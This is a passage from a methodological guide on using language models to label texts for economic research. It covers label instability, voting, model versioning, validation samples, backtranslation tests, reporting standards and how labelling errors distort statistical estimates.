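The answer format can also affect the label. Camuffo and colleagues asked three models whether business model A was better than B, first as a yes-or-no question, then on a five-point scale, then as a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "no" to the yes-or-no question but leaned toward "yes" on both scales. Another model, o4-mini, was fairly consistent. A researcher who changes the scale halfway through a project should therefore relabel the earlier texts.

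### A different model

McLaren and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more on average than any addition to the prompt. The best and worst models differed by more than 0.15 in average macro-F1, but a different model did best on each task. Llama 3.1, one of the weakest models overall, was the best at rating how far speakers in EU finance ministers' debates approved of a proposal. Qwen 3 did best on environmental impacts, DeepSeek R1 on economic news and GPT OSS on the topics of speeches in New Zealand's parliament.

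Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT OSS, with 20 billion parameters, tied for the best average and beat models more than three times as large. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 did better than the 14- and 32-billion versions. The researchers ran each model at its default temperature, between 0.6 and 1.0, so some of the smaller differences may be random, but those above 0.15 are unlikely to be.

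The ranking of methods can also depend on who made the gold labels. One comparison used sentences from central bank speeches that people found hard to classify as fact or feeling. Fine-tuned language models were more accurate than simple word-count methods when measured against one coder's labels, but less accurate when measured against another's.

Camuffo and colleagues gave their pair of business models to six commercial language models, 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time. The average kappa between language models was 0.026, but kappa is a poor measure here because it compares labels across different texts, and these models judged the same pair repeatedly. A language model that always chooses A will have a kappa of zero with any other, even one that agrees with it 75% of the time. The percentages are more informative. Five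 of the six language models chose A at least 75% of the time, so a majority vote within each would have produced A for all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Claude Sonnet 4 was among those five, so upgrading to this newer model from the same company would have reversed the usual answer.

### Comparing the sources of variation

To find out which source of variation matters most, a researcher has to vary several at once. Messing had three models label 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, using five prompt wordings and three temperatures, and ran every combination eight times. The 50,760 labels cost about $12. Disagreement between the models accounted for about 44% of the variance in the labels. Prompt wording and temperature accounted for less than 5% each, although Messing describes the figure for wording as a lower bound.

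These shares don't transfer directly to other projects. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and most responses were easy to judge. Messing's other datasets had different main sources of variation, so he recommends running a small pilot for each new task.

A simplified formula shows why the source matters. Suppose the economist wants the share of passages that are negative about debt, and estimates it from N passages with V prompts, M models and R runs of each combination. If the effects simply add up, then

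variance = σ²(texts)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(models)/M + σ²(runs)/(N × V × M × R)

Each σ is the standard deviation due to one source of variation. In the invented example below, σ is 50 percentage points for texts, 2 for prompts, 4 for models and 20 for runs. The baseline uses 2,500 passages, one prompt, one model and one run.

| Design | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.6 points |
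| Ten runs instead of one | 4.6 points |
| Four times as many passages | 4.5 points |
| Three prompts | 4.3 points |
| Three models | 3.2 points |

Random changes between runs mostly cancel out over 2,500 passages, so repeating the runs hardly helps. A model's general lean affects every passage in the same way, so averaging it out requires other models. Messing's projections for the chatbot responses follow the same pattern. Running three prompts once on each of three models would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all five prompts eight times on each of the three models would cut it by only another 3% at 120 times the cost.

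The usual confidence interval accounts only for variation between texts, so adding texts narrows it around the result from one particular model and prompt. Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The usual 95% interval contained the average over all models and prompts about as often as it should with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs. A bigger dataset can therefore make an economist more confident in a result that another model would not have given.

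Unstable labels can also help researchers find mistakes. Messing had three models judge whether 50 chatbot answers about state institutions favoured one country over another, and compared the results with the majority view of nine people. The more an answer's label varied across models, prompts and temperatures, the less often it matched the majority view, with a correlation of −0.68 between variability and accuracy. An economist who has time to read only 100 passages could start with those whose labels vary most.

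### What voting can do

The simplest remedy for unstable labels is to run the model several times and keep the most common label. Suppose there are two possible labels and each run is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five is right with probability

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of three, four and five right labels.

| One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
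|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Taking a majority vote across runs raises accuracy on passages where the model is usually right and lowers it on passages where the model is usually wrong. If a single run is right 60% of the time on half the passages and 40% of the time on the other half, overall accuracy is 50% with one run, five runs or 25. But agreement rises from 52% between two single runs to 74% between two majority votes of 25 runs each. A researcher who looked only at agreement would think the labels had improved.

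When a model gives one-word answers, a majority vote over enough random runs returns the model's most probable label. A single run at temperature zero normally returns the same label with less computation. Voting is more useful when the model reasons before it answers, because different chains of reasoning can lead to different labels. Voting at temperature zero achieves little because the runs are nearly identical.

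Wang and Wang found that combining three to five runs achieved most of the gain in consistency. The average share of results that matched the most common label rose by about eight percentage points, to 94%, for GPT-3.5-turbo and by about nine points, to 91%, for GPT-4o-mini. With newer models, voting also made sentiment labels somewhat more accurate. In simulated regressions that used the length of model-written summaries, the conclusion about significance was right 97.35% of the time despite random differences between runs. Wang and Wang conclude that there is little risk from "G-hacking", which means running a model repeatedly and reporting only the most convenient result. Their conclusion applies to repeated runs of one prompt and model. Trying different prompts or models can change a research conclusion much more easily.

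Voting over different prompts can cancel errors that come from one particular wording. In Liu's question task, average agreement for GPT-4o mini rose from 71% with single prompts to nearly 90% with votes over five prompts and 95% with ten. Accuracy rose by about 9% with ten prompts. Some of the extra agreement may come from shared prompts, because two groups of ten drawn from the same 20 will usually have several in common.

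Voting over different models can cancel more errors, but only if the models make different mistakes. Baranski and colleagues' three models all missed the same shorthand in players' messages, so a vote could not have recovered it. In Messing's test on state institutions, single combinations of model, prompt and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over models and temperatures gave 80% agreement, which was better than 73% of the single combinations. The rest did as well or better, but a researcher without gold labels cannot identify them.

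In *Learning to Aggregate Zero-Shot LLM Agents for Corporate Disclosure Classification*, Kirtac (2026) found only a small gain from combining prompts. Kirtac used three prompts, focused on past performance, future guidance and risk, to label 18,420 company disclosures, and tested whether the labels predicted the next day's share price. On the test set, the best single prompt had a balanced accuracy of 0.561, where 0.5 is chance, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.573. The vote scored 0.642 where all three labels agreed and 0.558 where they split two to one.

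A small statistical model that learned a weight for each prompt did better, at 0.612. But Kirtac trained it on share prices, so it learned what moves prices. An economist who wants to measure how managers talk about debt would have to train it on human labels instead.

A researcher can save money by collecting extra votes only for doubtful passages. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2025) have other models label a passage when the gap between the first model's top two choices is small. This method misses passages where the first model is confidently wrong, so the researcher still needs to check a random sample of the confident labels.

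### When a hosted model changes or disappears

A commercial provider can update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. Suppose the economist labels earnings calls from 2015 to 2025 with one model, and the provider replaces it before the 2026 calls arrive. If the new model uses "negative" more often, the debt index will fall in 2026 even if managers talk exactly as before. The safest response is to relabel all the years with the new model. If that costs too much, the economist can compare the two models' labels on the same sample of calls to see how much of the fall comes from the switch.

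Many providers offer both a dated version of a model and a general name that always points to the latest version. Using the dated version prevents most unannounced changes, but the provider will eventually withdraw it. Camuffo and colleagues also recommend keeping a fixed set of texts and relabelling them at intervals. For example, if about three of 200 labels normally change between runs but 20 change in March, the provider has probably altered something. Benoit and colleagues made a similar check by repeating their manifesto scoring after three months.

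Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid this problem because the researcher can keep the file, but the researcher still has to keep careful records. McLaren and colleagues used compressed versions of their models, which store each parameter with fewer digits, and a different level of compression is effectively a different model. They also found that the versions of DeepSeek R1 they had downloaded were built on two unrelated families. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions came from Llama and the others from Qwen, but the names didn't indicate this. That may explain why the 8-billion version did so well.

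They recommend reporting the exact model version and size, the compression method, the full prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of examples and how they were chosen, and the hardware. They also ask for running time and energy use, which matter less for reproducing labels but help others plan.

If a model has already gone, its replacement needs testing. Cheng and colleagues propose a regression for this as part of SILICON, their procedure for labelling texts in management research. Both models label the same gold sample, and each label counts as 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest version, with two models, is

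ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × R

Here p is the probability of a match, and R is 1 for the replacement and 0 for the old model. If the old model matches 85% of the time and the replacement 80%, β is −0.35. Passages that are difficult for one model tend to be difficult for the other, so the standard errors are clustered by passage. The models count as equivalent if β is not significantly different from zero. By this test, the open model GPT-OSS-120B could replace GPT-4o in most of the seven applications.

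The test is easy to run, but it can miss real differences. Cheng and colleagues suggest samples of 100 to 200 documents. With 150 documents and two models that are each about 85% accurate, a difference in accuracy of less than about eight percentage points would usually not be significant if their errors were unrelated. A nonsignificant result may therefore only mean that the sample was too small. It would be better to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

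Two models can also be equally accurate but wrong about different passages. If each is right 85% of the time, they could disagree on as many as 30% of the passages. The new model might make most of its mistakes on airlines, for example, where the old model made few. The economist should compare the two sets of labels directly, by industry and by year, before joining them into one index.

When no replacement model is good enough, stored outputs at least preserve the original result. Kirtac kept the text and identifier of every disclosure, the prompts, model names, settings and seed, and the raw answers and the labels extracted from them. With files like these, another researcher can rerun the regression exactly and look for errors in the labels, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. However, the researcher cannot label new texts the same way, and any wrong labels remain in the files.

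## Checking labels before using them

Repeated runs cannot show whether labels are right, so researchers also need a gold sample, often called a validation sample.

### The basic procedure

An economist with 2,500 passages from earnings calls could proceed as follows.

1. Write the codebook, including a rule for passages that do not mention a topic, and try it out on a few dozen passages.
2. Draw two separate random samples from the full collection, one for developing the prompt and one for the final test.
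3. Have at least two people label both samples, working apart and without seeing any of the model's labels. Record how often they agree on each category, then have them settle their disagreements to produce the gold labels.
4. Try out and revise prompts on the development sample only.
5. Fix the codebook, prompt, model and settings, run the model once on the test sample, and report that result.

*The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) recommends at least 100 to 200 texts for each sample.

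The separate test sample is necessary because the best-scoring of many prompts owes part of its score to luck. Suppose the economist tries 20 prompts on 150 passages, each prompt is really 80% accurate, and their errors are unrelated. By chance alone, the best prompt will score about 86%, but it will score only about 80% on new passages. Revising the prompt after a disappointing final test creates the same problem, because the test sample then becomes a second development sample. The next test therefore needs new passages.

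### Why coders should not see the model's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) used 410 crowd workers to test whether checking a model's labels is less work than labelling from scratch. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations among New Yorkers about Covid vaccines and community support, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B.

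| | Coders without suggestions | Coders with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's average F1 against the coders | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama's average F1 against the coders | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 91 seconds |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the human standard. A majority of coders chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had listed when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did, even if they were told on screen that the suggestions came from AI. With GPT-4's suggestions, the theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19, an increase that would change the results of a study of why people got vaccinated.

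Agreement between coders cannot reveal this problem, because the suggestions also raise agreement. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five coders chose rose from 8% when they worked unaided to 38% when the screen highlighted the themes in advance. The coders also felt more confident with the highlighting. They worked more slowly, perhaps partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

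These were crowd workers with a subjective task, and trained coders with a precise codebook might be less swayed by suggestions. But crowd workers may also consult a model on their own. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of them use language models for their tasks.

In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the coders had the final say but mostly accepted the model's suggestions, which also casts doubt on a common division of labour. Lin and Zhang suggest using the model as the main coder when the dataset is large, the task is simple and some error is acceptable. For smaller and harder projects, they suggest having it summarise the text and propose a label with reasons, while a person decides. They consider this second arrangement relatively low-risk because the person has the final say.

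Lin and Zhang used three prompting styles to have GPT-4 label *New York Times* articles, then compared the labels with an existing database of American protests.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether police were present | 82% to 85% |
| Size of the protest, in six bands | 46% to 50% |
| Types of protest activity | 41% to 56% |

The scoring in the last row is lenient, because an answer counted as right if it included every activity in the database, even if it added others. GPT-4 was also less consistent on the harder questions. Over 25 runs on 200 articles, its consistency score was 0.93 for police presence and 0.52 for protest size, where 1 is perfect. The model is therefore least reliable on the kind of task where it would serve as an assistant, and coders who follow its suggestions there will copy the most mistakes. An economist who uses a model this way should still have people label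 some passages unaided, to measure how much the suggestions change the labels.

### What a sample of 200 can show

A category that applies to 5% of the collection will appear about 10 times in a random sample of 200 passages. If the model finds eight of those 10, its estimated recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The model could be missing half the cases or almost none. For a share p of n cases, a standard formula for the interval is

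[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here n is 10 instead of 200 because recall is calculated only from passages in the category. The next table keeps the category at 5% of passages and estimated recall at 80%.

| Random sample | True cases | Cases found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
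| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

The first row could easily have been worse, since a sample of 200 may contain as few as four true cases. The same 200 passages are still enough to estimate overall accuracy. If the model labels 180 of them correctly, the interval for accuracy is 85% to 93%. A paper can therefore report a fairly precise accuracy figure even when its sample contains very little information about the one category it studies. Checking errors category by category, as Kotte recommends, requires enough true cases in each category.

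### Enriched samples and weights

In the earlier example of an enriched sample, a coder read 100 of the 300 passages labelled "negative" and found that 80 were correct. The coder then read 200 of the other 2,200 passages and found six that should also have been labelled "negative".

Pooling the two groups would give a recall of 80/86, or 93%. That is too high because the coder read one in three passages from the first group but only one in eleven from the second. Each passage the coder read has to be weighted by the number of passages it represents.

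weight = passages in the group / passages read from the group

The weights here are 3 and 11, which give the earlier estimate of 78%. A paper that enriches its sample but leaves out the weights can make a mediocre model look excellent.

This design gives a tighter estimate of precision but not of recall. It includes 100 passages that the model labelled "negative", whereas a plain random sample of 300 would include only about 36, so the interval for precision narrows from 65–90% to 71–87%. The interval for recall is roughly 63% to 89% under either design, because it depends mostly on the few negative passages that the model missed.

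To estimate recall more precisely, the economist has to read more passages where missed cases are likely. Suppose 300 of the 2,200 passages contain a word such as "loan" and 1,900 do not, and a coder reads 100 at random from each group. Each passage read then represents 3 passages in the first group or 19 in the second. If the coder finds 18 negative passages in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 54 missed cases and a recall of 82%. One negative passage in the second group would add 19 missed cases and lower the estimated recall to 77%. The economist should therefore still read plenty of passages without the keyword, and have two people check any that turn out to be negative.

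### How good the human standard is

All these figures are calculated as if the gold labels were correct. If one gold label in ten is wrong, a perfect model will score only 90%, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the coders will score higher than the perfect one.

Human labels can be a weak standard for checking a model's labels. Bermejo and colleagues compared models with outsourced coders on 210 Spanish news articles about a programme that paid municipalities' overdue bills. The coders were 146 students, with an average age of 19, who each read three articles for course credit. Their tasks included deciding whether an article criticised the municipal government and, if so, who criticised it.

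| Same answer from | Whether there was criticism | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 58% | 37% |
| Two runs of the same model | 97% to 100% | 92% to 99.5% |

The students agreed with one another so rarely that outperforming them is weak evidence that the models are good enough for research. The researchers replaced students who failed an attention check or left early, and the newer models also outperformed the better half of the students, so lack of effort is not an obvious explanation for the students' poor results. The questions required political knowledge, such as a named councillor's party. The students' accuracy also improved between the first article and the second, so some training might have helped.

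The experts' labels were better but still open to question. One author labelled every article, and a second person was given the article and those labels before answering the same questions. The two agreed on 82% to 91% of articles, depending on the task. When an article criticised the municipal government, they agreed on who made the criticism only 73% of the time. If the second person leaned toward the first person's labels, as the crowd workers leaned toward GPT-4's, these figures overstate how often the two would have agreed independently. This bias would not favour the models in particular, since the first labels came from a person.

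A fairer approach is to check whether the model agrees with competent coders about as well as they agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each coder in turn, based on how well each matches the remaining coders. It warns that a researcher could make a model pass by choosing weak coders, and therefore recommends always reporting how often the coders agreed. The standard used by Baranski and colleagues, that a model should differ from people no more than people differ from each other, has the same weakness.

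### Tests that need no human labels

Researchers can find some errors without gold labels by using texts for which they already know the right answer. The simplest test uses texts known to lack the topic. Lin and Zhang asked Llama 3 8B whether articles mentioned police at an event, and it answered yes for two articles that did not. One was about the politician David Duke taking his oath of office in Louisiana, and the model's explanation was that police would probably have attended. The other was about student editors who handed out their publications in protest. A few hundred articles known not to mention police would show how common the error is, and Wang and Song recommend including some with recognisable names in every validation sample.

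In the opposite test, the economist takes passages about warehouses or new products and adds a sentence such as "Our lenders have given us until March to repay." The correct label for debt then changes from "not mentioned" to "negative", and the share of passages where the model makes that change is an estimate of recall. It is also worth varying the position of the added sentence and the length of the passage. Bermejo and colleagues found that models and students both did worse on the longest articles in four of the five tasks, and they cite evidence that models pay less attention to the middle of a long text.

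Planted sentences probably stand out more than real ones, because nothing else in the passage leads up to them. A model that finds them all may therefore still miss a manager's vague remark, though failing to find them indicates a serious problem. The economist can also run Halterman and Keith's category-order test on the same passages. None of these tests estimates how often labels are wrong on ordinary passages.

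### Turning labels back into text

Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, proposes a more ambitious test in a March 2026 working paper that gives her own views, not the Federal Reserve's. She reasons that if a label captures what a passage expresses, a model given only the label and a rough description should be able to write a similar passage.

1. The model labels a passage, for example as "negative".
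2. The model writes 100 new passages with that label. The prompt also describes the kind of text, its subject and its length.
3. A program converts all the passages into embeddings and calculates the average similarity between the original and the new ones.
4. The program repeats the calculation with passages that the model wrote itself in place of the original. The label fails if the real passage scores below 95% of these.

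The result counts only if two conditions hold. For backtranslation, the model must label its own "negative" passages "negative" at least 90% of the time. For separation, passages written for different labels must differ in meaning.

Hansen first tried backtranslation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five short texts, including part of an earnings call and a Reddit comment. All five sentiment labels passed when the choices were positive, neutral and negative. On a five-step scale, the model labelled two texts "mostly negative", and both labels failed. When asked to write "mostly negative" texts, the model later gave only 5% to 7% of them that label. This is a useful sign that the scale is too fine, and the test requires no human labour.

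Hansen also asked the model whether each text discussed a given topic, once with a topic that was present and once with one that was absent. The model answered nine of the ten questions correctly. The test rejected the wrong answer, but it also rejected two of the right ones. One wrong answer is too few to show how often the test detects errors.

### The results on financial news

The main application used 200 sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. Human coders had been unanimous on half of them and nearly evenly split on the others.

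| | Coders unanimous | Coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that met both conditions | 84 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Labels that passed the test | 82% | 68% |
| Labels that matched the human label | 92% | 65% |

Hansen concludes that the test is a practical alternative to human benchmarks and can identify meaning that people miss. The model disagreed with the coders on 36 sentences, all of which the coders had marked neutral. For 21 of them, the model's label passed the test. In one of these sentences, a company expected restructuring costs of about €30 million. The coders unanimously chose "neutral", but the model chose "negative", which is a reasonable view of how an investor would react.

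But the test barely distinguishes labels that people support from labels that they reject. Among the sentences that the model called positive, 16 of the 24 that all the coders also called positive passed, as did three of the five that they all called neutral. When the coders disagreed with each other, the corresponding pass rates were 58% and 50%. Either the coders were wrong about as often when they rejected a positive label as when they supported one, or the test mostly measures something other than sentiment.

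The separation condition, which is meant to check that "positive" and "negative" passages differ, also has a problem. Hansen compares the average similarity between the two kinds of passage with a threshold, but the paper's procedure derives that threshold from further comparisons of "positive" with "negative" passages. The test would therefore pass about 95% of the time even if the two kinds of passage were identical. All 55 separation tests in the worked examples passed, including the one between "negative" and "mostly negative" for a text where backtranslation had failed.

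This weakens the news results in particular, because the prompt for them included the original sentence as a guide to style and topic. Hansen relies on the separation condition to keep the new sentences from depending too heavily on the original.

### One error in both directions

Hansen acknowledges that the test cannot detect a model whose errors in reading and writing cancel out. She considers this highly unlikely, since both errors would have to be systematic and match perfectly.

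A model may make the same mistake when it writes passages to test a label as it made when it assigned the label, so the test can miss the error. Suppose the model labels a costly pay rise "positive" because it treats any pay rise as good news. It describes pay rises when asked for passages that are positive about wages, and pay cuts when asked for negative ones. It then labels all of them as intended, so backtranslation succeeds. The two sets of passages also differ from each other, and the original text resembles the "positive" set, so the wrong label passes every check.

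Hansen defends the method by arguing that it is fair to expect a model to write what it can recognise, because it uses the same network for both. If so, a mistaken idea of a category will affect both what the model writes and what it recognises. Having a different model write the passages would help only where the two models misunderstand different things.

Backtranslation is still worth running before anyone pays for human coders. When Hansen asked the model to judge whether the annual-report text was clear or vague, it recovered the label 65% of the time without definitions and 100% of the time with them. An economist can use such results to find vaguely defined categories, then test the final labels against labels from human coders. But the method doesn't suit every category, since a model may recognise hate speech but refuse to write it.

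### What journals ask authors to report

Journals' rules on AI mostly require authors to disclose that they used it, which is easier than showing that the labels are right. In April 2026, the editors of the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) asked for the exact version of each model and called a generic name such as "ChatGPT" "insufficient" (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026, *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors*). The current AJPS policy, from August, asks for the version only "when available", but makes failure to disclose grounds for rejecting a paper.

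*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, presents the most detailed standard, a voluntary 14-item checklist called GUIDE-LLM. They developed it by polling a panel of experts, with 68 members in the first round and 80 in the second. Each item needed the support of more than two thirds of the panel.

| | AJPS, April | AJPS, August | GUIDE-LLM |
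|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact, or as close as possible | When available | Exact |
| Prompts | Not requested | Not requested | Exact text and how it changed |
| Human checks | How much, and by whom | How much | Coders, sample and agreement |

Under the *GUIDE-LLM* item on human checks, researchers report whether people labelled the texts independently or only approved the model's answers, and whether the sample was random or enriched. Readers could use these details to detect contaminated gold labels and missing weights. Comparing the model with others and reporting possible biases that could affect the conclusions are optional because these items did not get enough votes.

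*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) treats an expert-coded sample as the minimum requirement for using any language model. It also asks researchers to release the codebook and explain how changes to the prompt affected the output, but acknowledges that this reporting cannot stop them from choosing the prompt that gives the result they want. *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research* therefore adds procedures for checking whether the findings hold when the prompt changes. In computer science, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates essential criteria, such as publishing prompts and model versions, from recommendations.

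Economists must also follow older rules that were not written for language models. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to deposit every program that turns raw data into the data they analyse, even if they cannot share the raw data. A script that sends earnings calls to a model is such a program, and it normally contains the prompt. The economist should also deposit the model's original answers, the gold labels and any sampling weights.

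## How label errors distort statistical results, and how to correct for them

Economists usually use thousands of labels to calculate a share, a difference or a regression coefficient. An error rate that seems harmless in a test sample can change that result a lot.

Suppose a model labels passages from earnings calls as negative about debt or not. It finds 80% of the negative passages (its recall) and wrongly labels 10% of the others negative (its false-positive rate). The share of passages that it labels negative is then

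observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of negative passages but also labels 10% of other passages as negative. If 30% of airlines' passages and 20% of retailers' passages are really negative, the model labels 31% and 24% as negative. The figure for airlines is almost right because the missed passages and the passages wrongly labeled negative nearly cancel out. But the gap between the industries shrinks from 10 points to 7, because the airlines' extra 10 points of negative passages add 8 points of correct labels and remove 1 point of false ones.

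Label errors can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose 20% of passages are negative in both industries and the model catches 80% of them, but its false-positive rate is 10% for airlines and 5% for retailers. The model then labels 24% of airline passages and 20% of retailer passages as negative. With 5,000 passages from each industry, the usual test would find this gap highly significant, and adding passages would tend to make it more significant without correcting the error.

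If the economist knows the error rates, the formula also works in reverse.

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For airlines this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The correction needs separate, fairly precise error rates for each industry. If the economist estimated the false-positive rate for airlines at 8% instead of 10%, the answer would be 22%.

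### Labels as explanatory variables

In the economist's regression, talk about debt is the explanatory variable and later investment is the outcome. Suppose each company gets one label and 30% of companies are really negative about debt. As before, the model labels 80% of those companies negative, along with 10% of the others. Then 77.4% of the companies labelled negative really are (24/31), as are 8.7% of the rest (6/69). Comparing the two labelled groups therefore captures only about 69% of the true difference in investment (77.4% − 8.7%), so a 10-point difference looks like 6.9 points.

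The measured difference shrinks much more when a label is rare. If only 5% of companies are really negative, 30% of the negative labels are correct, and the 10-point difference appears as 2.8 points.

This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to investment. This assumption fails if, as in the earlier example, the model mislabels talk about falling margins as talk about debt.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give general formulas for both uses of a label. When the label is the outcome,

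estimated slope = true slope + slope of the errors

The last term is the slope from a regression of the errors (model label minus correct label) on the explanatory variable. When the label is the explanatory variable,

estimated slope = a × true slope + b

The value of a is 0.69 in the first example, and b measures how much the label reflects other causes of the outcome, such as falling margins. An accuracy score measures neither the slope of the errors nor b.

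### Why a more accurate model can give a worse estimate

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) illustrates how label errors distort results, using 10,000 simulated patient records. Three simulated coders label the records for a researcher who wants to know whether a new drug causes more side effects than an old one.

| Coder's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
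| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug, 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% with the new drug, 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder gives the estimate closest to the truth, 0.38 too low. The second coder's estimate is 0.63 too low, which makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the third's is 0.43 too high. Yang and Wang chose these error patterns, so the simulation shows what can happen but not how often.

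They also rescored essays from a trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 American first- and second-graders. Human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, all statistically significant. The programme appears to work whichever model scores the essays, but a comparison of its cost with its benefit would depend on the model.

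A model's agreement with the graders did not reliably predict how close its estimate of the effect would be to theirs. GPT-oss-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the graders' scores (0.73), but Gemma-3-27B's scores, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the estimate closest to the graders'. Part of the general drop in the estimates may be due to ordinary noise, which lowers an effect expressed in standard deviations of the score.

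In a second reanalysis, the conclusion depended on which model labeled the news. The original study had found that officials tended to get credit for good news in Russian state television's economic coverage. Some models' labels reproduced this finding, but with other models' labels, officials were more likely to get the blame for bad news.

### The LLM hacking study

In the largest test of LLM hacking, researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

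Each hypothesis was tested by running the same regression twice, once with human labels and once with model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the effect was significant at the 5% level in only one regression, or if it was significant in both but in opposite directions.

| Labels from | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
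| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column is a share of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two are shares of the hypotheses for which human labels did show one. The overall risk is the average over these two groups, weighted equally however many hypotheses each contains, so the often-quoted 31% is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. The smallest Llama model's overall risk was barely better than that of random guessing.

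Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was wrong by about 40% on average. It was within 10% of the figure from human labels in only 2.7% of cases.

The researchers also measured how often someone could deliberately get a wrong result by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models, someone could still produce a false effect for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a real one for 68.1%.

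These figures depend heavily on the number of attempts. Eighteen models and five prompts make 90 combinations. If each gave a false positive 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 99% of the time. The 94.4% shows how easy cheating is, but the 26% for a single combination is more serious, because it is about five times the false positive rate that a 5% test should have.

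High accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still led to them half the time. Agreement between human coders did not predict the risk. The best predictor was whether a difference was significant in the first place, followed by the task. But the regression with all the predictors explained only 15% of the variation in risk, so a researcher could not have used it to tell which conclusions were safe.

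The study's review of earlier research found that researchers usually choose a model by ranking candidates on a small human-labelled sample. Doing so lowered the risk by only about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, which was the best choice 49% of the time.

### How firm the standard is

The study treats the result from human labels as correct, although a second team of coders might have reached a different result. Suppose coders give a label to 150 of 500 texts in one group and 122 of 500 in another. The difference is significant (p = 0.047). If another team gave the label to just one more text in the second group, the p-value would rise to 0.055 and the difference would no longer be significant. A model whose labels also showed a significant difference would then be counted as wrong.

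The risk was highest near this threshold, where the rate of false effects approached 70%. Some of those errors are probably disagreements about results that could easily have fallen on either side of it. The researchers had removed texts on which coders disagreed, which makes the human labels look more reliable than they would be in ordinary research. Many tasks also had only one coder per text.

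The 0.05 threshold can't explain all of the errors. Error rates stayed high even where the human result's p-value was far from 0.05, and a reversed effect requires two significant results in opposite directions. The researchers also report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

A second set of human labels would give a better baseline. Baranski and colleagues' study of bargaining experiments offers a rough comparison, since model labels and research assistants' labels gave different results on significance in two of twelve tests. If two teams of people typically disagreed that often, about half of the 31% would be no worse than normal, but the hacking study doesn't show whether they do.

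### Results with newer models

The study's models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. More recent evidence comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show directly how far the 31% has fallen.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models score the same work tasks with the same rules to measure how exposed occupations are to language models. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. In one analysis, the choice of model changed the size of the effect by a factor of 2.4. In another, at the level of US counties, it changed the effect from significantly negative to positive but insignificant. These disagreements do not show which model was right.

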